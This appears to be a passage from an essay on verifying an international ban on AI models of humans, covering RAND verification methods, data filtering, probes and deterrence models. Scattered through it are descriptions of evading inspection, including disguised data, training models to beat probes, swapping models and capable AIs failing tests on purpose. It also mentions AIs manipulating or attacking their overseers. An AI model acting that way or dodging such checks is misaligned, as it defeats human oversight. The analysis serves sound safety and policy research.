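Inspectors could also demand proof, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how they might get it. The developer hands over its data, its training code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy, using the declared data, and check whether this produces the next copy. They also check that the declared work accounts for everything the developer's chips could have done in that time.

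This check is more likely to catch a developer that used human text often than one that used it rarely. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer saves 1,000 copies and inspectors repeat 60 randomly chosen stretches of training between them. If the developer slipped human text into 50 stretches, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it used human text in only five, the chance is about 27%.

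Baker and colleagues say that their methods could verify a rule on 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power. One per cent of a 10-trillion-token training set is 100 billion tokens, or roughly a million books, and an AI could learn a great deal about people from that much text.

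A cheating developer could also disguise its data, for instance by encoding novels as tables of numbers. Baker and colleagues list testing for data designed to fool these checks as an unsolved problem.

Even if the developer declares everything honestly, someone has to decide which documents are allowed. Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so software would have to do most of the sorting. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how well this can work, though its subject was biological weapons. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data after filtering out documents related to such weapons.

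Their filter first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents had too few of these terms to need further review. A small AI classifier then judged the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred.

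A filter can cheaply keep an AI ignorant of a rarely discussed subject, such as dangerous viruses, but text about people is nearly everywhere. A word search for "want", "afraid" or "she" would flag much of the web. Even a physics textbook that warns students about a common mistake reveals something about how people make mistakes. If half of a 10-trillion-token collection concerned people and a filter caught 99.9% of that half, it would still miss 5 billion tokens, enough to fill about 50,000 books.

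O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. A human model probably contains both precise knowledge and general tendencies, so a filter might remove everything about a particular engineer but leave a general sense of what pleases people.

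The resistance to fine-tuning might not carry over either. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But anyone who wants to teach an AI about people can download novels and forum posts for free.

### Testing what the AI can do

Inspectors could question the finished AI instead of examining its data. Psychologists test young children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that she has a false belief. Inspectors could ask an AI harder questions of this kind, such as which of two flawed transit plans a tired official would approve.

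If the AI gets such questions right far more often than chance, and the test is a good one, it can predict people. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their original four-option biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. A test of human modelling with a similar flaw would overstate what a system knows about people.

Wrong answers prove much less. An AI trained only on formal mathematics might fail because it can't read the question. A developer could train its AI to fail, or a capable AI might fail on purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that dishonest developers might recognise an inspector's questions or internet address and arrange a misleading answer. Testing the products a company sells shows nothing about the systems it keeps to itself.

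Training the AI to predict people would be a better test than asking it questions. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote found that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability. It usually adds a thin layer on top, and a little more training brings the ability back. Inspectors could therefore fine-tune a copy of the suspect AI on a small amount of text about people. If the copy became good at predicting people after 50 steps, the AI probably had the ability already, while slow progress would be evidence that it did not.

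This is probably the strongest behavioural test available, but it requires a copy of the model, which developers guard more closely than anything else. It could also wrongly flag an AI that has no human models. A highly capable scientific AI might learn psychology from a few examples because it learns everything quickly, and inspectors would have no equally capable AI known to lack human models to compare it with.

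### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it runs. They commonly use a *probe*, a small program trained to read a fact from that internal activity. To look for a model of the user, researchers could feed the AI messages from experts and beginners, record its activity, and train a probe to guess whether an expert or a beginner wrote each message. If the probe also guesses well on new messages, the activity contains information about the user's expertise.

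This doesn't show that the AI uses the information. Experts may write longer words, and the probe may have picked up on those. A probe might also find nothing because the AI stores the information in a form the probe cannot detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Rivals would need such evidence because, if an American probe flagged a Chinese model, Chinese experts would have to believe the result.

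Garrabrant nevertheless thought that the possibility of looking inside an AI was the best argument for leaving out human models, and in the 2021 discussion he said that the 2019 post had missed it. If an AI may model people for honest purposes, its overseer has to tell honest modelling from manipulation, and the two look very similar. For example, a good teacher and a swindler both work out what their listener believes and what would change his mind. If the AI may not model people at all, the overseer only has to tell thinking about physics from thinking about humans.

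He guessed that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to make that distinction even for a superintelligent AI. He saw no hope of their distinguishing an AI trying to manipulate its overseer from one doing legitimate work with human guidance.

Garrabrant imagined researchers checking for something like mutual information between the AI's internal activity and people. Donald Hobson, an audience member, objected that this threshold was too low, because a system that understands chemistry shares some information with human bodies, which are made of chemicals. He proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong measure and said the right concept might not have been invented yet.

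Another participant asked whether reasoning about decision-makers in general should also be forbidden. An AI that knew nothing about humans could still work out that somebody must be running it, and attack them. Shah would count such reasoning as forbidden, which would make a game theory textbook suspect even though it is pure mathematics. Garrabrant found reasoning about decision-makers in general less frightening than reasoning about humans, but he worried that an AI might need the general kind to do anything very powerful.

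Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its work lies close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that people could oversee it anyway, by watching for signs of deception inside it and judging the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers. He also doubted that anyone can sharply separate good reasoning from what humans want. If he is right, a very capable physics AI might not fall clearly on either side of Garrabrant's line.

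Both men were thinking of developers who check their own AI and want to know the truth. A rival that wants to hide something can train the model it shows inspectors until their probes find nothing. It can also show them a different model from the one it uses, and then even perfect probes wouldn't help.

Part of Garrabrant's argument still holds. If the rule forbids all advanced AI from modelling people, an inspector who finds that a system can predict its engineers' reactions doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive the engineers. A rule against manipulation would require that proof, and a rival could always claim that its AI was only meant to be helpful.

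### After the inspectors leave

A system that passes every test can still be changed afterwards. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, but the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are mainly for activities that use thousands of chips for months. A developer could pass an inspection with a system and start training it on human ratings the same day, using too few chips for anyone to notice.

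A company might not even have to retrain the AI. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about biological threats, the models used it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen topic, prevented this. But none of the safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A company could likewise give a scientific AI a psychology handbook and an engineer's old emails, as long as the AI could read English.

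Negotiators would have to stop developers from pairing the AI with a separate chat model, which is hard to detect because each system looks compliant when inspectors examine it alone. Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between them, might eventually let inspectors track even small uses of a leading model. The developer could encrypt the model so that only monitored chips could run it. These measures might prevent a direct connection between the two systems, but they wouldn't stop an employee from reading the scientific AI's plan and typing it into a chatbot.

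### What a fairly good test would find

Suppose somebody does develop a good test, and inspectors apply it to 20 systems, two of which contain forbidden human models. The test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent systems. On average the inspectors get

$$2 \times 0.9 = 1.8 \text{ true alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 18 \times 0.05 = 0.9 \text{ false alarms}$$

so a third of the systems they flag are innocent. They have an 81% chance of catching both violators, but also a 60% chance of accusing at least one innocent developer.

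If violators learn to evade the test and it catches only 20% of them, the average number of true alarms falls to 0.4. The average number of false alarms stays at 0.9, so more than two-thirds of the alarms are now false.

Inspectors could give every flagged system a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 1.62 true alarms and only 0.045 false ones. But the mistakes might well not be independent. A physics AI that fails the first test because its textbooks discuss students' errors may fail any similar test for the same reason.

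A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate further, not to impose sanctions. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest gradually more severe steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the developer's chips and partial penalties. A rival that feared espionage might refuse the investigation or the intrusive checks, and its refusal would itself look suspicious.

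### What inspectors could check today

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer did the training it declared, that the declared models and data obey the rule, that known data centres aren't running anything undeclared, and that there are no secret data centres. A developer that cheats will exploit whichever check is weakest, so making the other three stronger doesn't help much.

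They propose six largely independent ways to carry out these tasks. The last column of the table applies each of them to human models.

| Method | How it works | What it might reveal about human models |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of their own activity | The data and code used in training |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Undeclared training, or a link to a second AI |
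| Sensors | Instruments measure power use, and inspectors repeat samples of the work | Training missing from the developer's declaration |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A hidden store of human text, or a secret team of raters |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Conflicting accounts of what an AI is for |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Systems that the developer never declared |

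In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They thought a determined state could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. Their paper had not been formally peer reviewed, but it drew on 18 expert interviews.

Methods that rely on insiders would detect some violations more easily than others. A company that collects human ratings on a large scale needs many raters, and one of them may talk. Training on a hidden copy of the web might need only a few loyal engineers. Even though many people worked on its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union hid the programme's size until a senior scientist defected.

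Inspectors also have to examine an AI without stealing it. Some chips offer *confidential computing*, which lets a developer supply its model and an inspector supply a test, while the chip reveals only the result. The inspector can keep the test secret, so the developer can't train its AI to pass it. The British AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be vulnerable to hacking. A search for human models would also probably require human inspectors to follow up on much of what they find, which Baker and colleagues say creates more risk of leaks than running a fixed test.

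With all of this, inspectors would know which model they were looking at and how the developer had made it. Baker and colleagues leave it to others to choose the rule and the tests that go with it. If somebody invented a reliable test for human models, these methods could help inspectors run it on the right system.

More recent work has much the same focus. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed international agreements on AI. These include satellites that use visible and infrared light, which might find a secret data centre but couldn't show whether its developers were training an AI on physics or psychology.

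*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is closer to the problem because it covers how governments could verify limits on research, which is less visible than chips. Among other things, it considers that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the most capable AI. Governments could watch those people and ask what they are working on. The paper deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should forbid, so governments would still have to decide which kinds of research on people to allow.

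A company that sells a chat assistant to the public can't hide that its AI understands people, so this violation would be obvious without any of these methods. A company would also make most of its money from human models by selling chat assistants. Secret violations are a greater worry with governments, which could use an AI with human models for diplomacy or propaganda without selling it to anyone.

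### How long cheating stays hidden

Even an imperfect inspection can deter cheating if it shortens the time that a cheat has to itself. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in a version of their model in which two firms have agreed to advance no faster than safety research. Each can see its rival's AI only after a delay of $L$, when the rival releases it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps to the safe speed $g$ builds up a lead of

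$$L \times (1 - g)$$

If the safe speed is half of full speed and the honest firm takes six months to discover the cheating, the cheat gains a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. The honest firm then starts racing too, but it never catches up.

Whether the firms can keep to the safe pace depends on both the delay and the danger. With the parameters that gave limits of 0.5 and 1 on the effective hazard, there are three cases:

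- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain the safe pace however quickly they discover cheating.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.
- Above 1, they can sustain it at any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a cheat.

In the middle case, the longest detection delay that still allows restraint grows quickly with the hazard. If the hazard is constant and the firms discount future profits at the rate Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, their formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms that are less afraid of a catastrophe therefore need much faster detection. But a short delay doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms could still race in any of the three cases.

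Hidden human models could be harder to deter than hidden progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns nothing from a new AI until it releases it, which also reveals the AI to its rival. But a government that secretly used human models to prepare for trade negotiations would benefit immediately and might never reveal them. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for a company that has to sell its AI.

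Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal progress. Someone inside a company could notice a new contract for human raters months before anyone tests the finished AI. But the evaluators now at OpenAI work on terms the company sets, and a foreign rival would have to agree to let evaluators in.

Detection may also have to become faster over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed by two countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. The two can keep cooperating as long as each country's gains from the agreement cover its costs for the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Monitoring what an AI knows would probably cost more than counting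 chips, so a rule against human models would have to be worth more to both countries than a limit on computing power.
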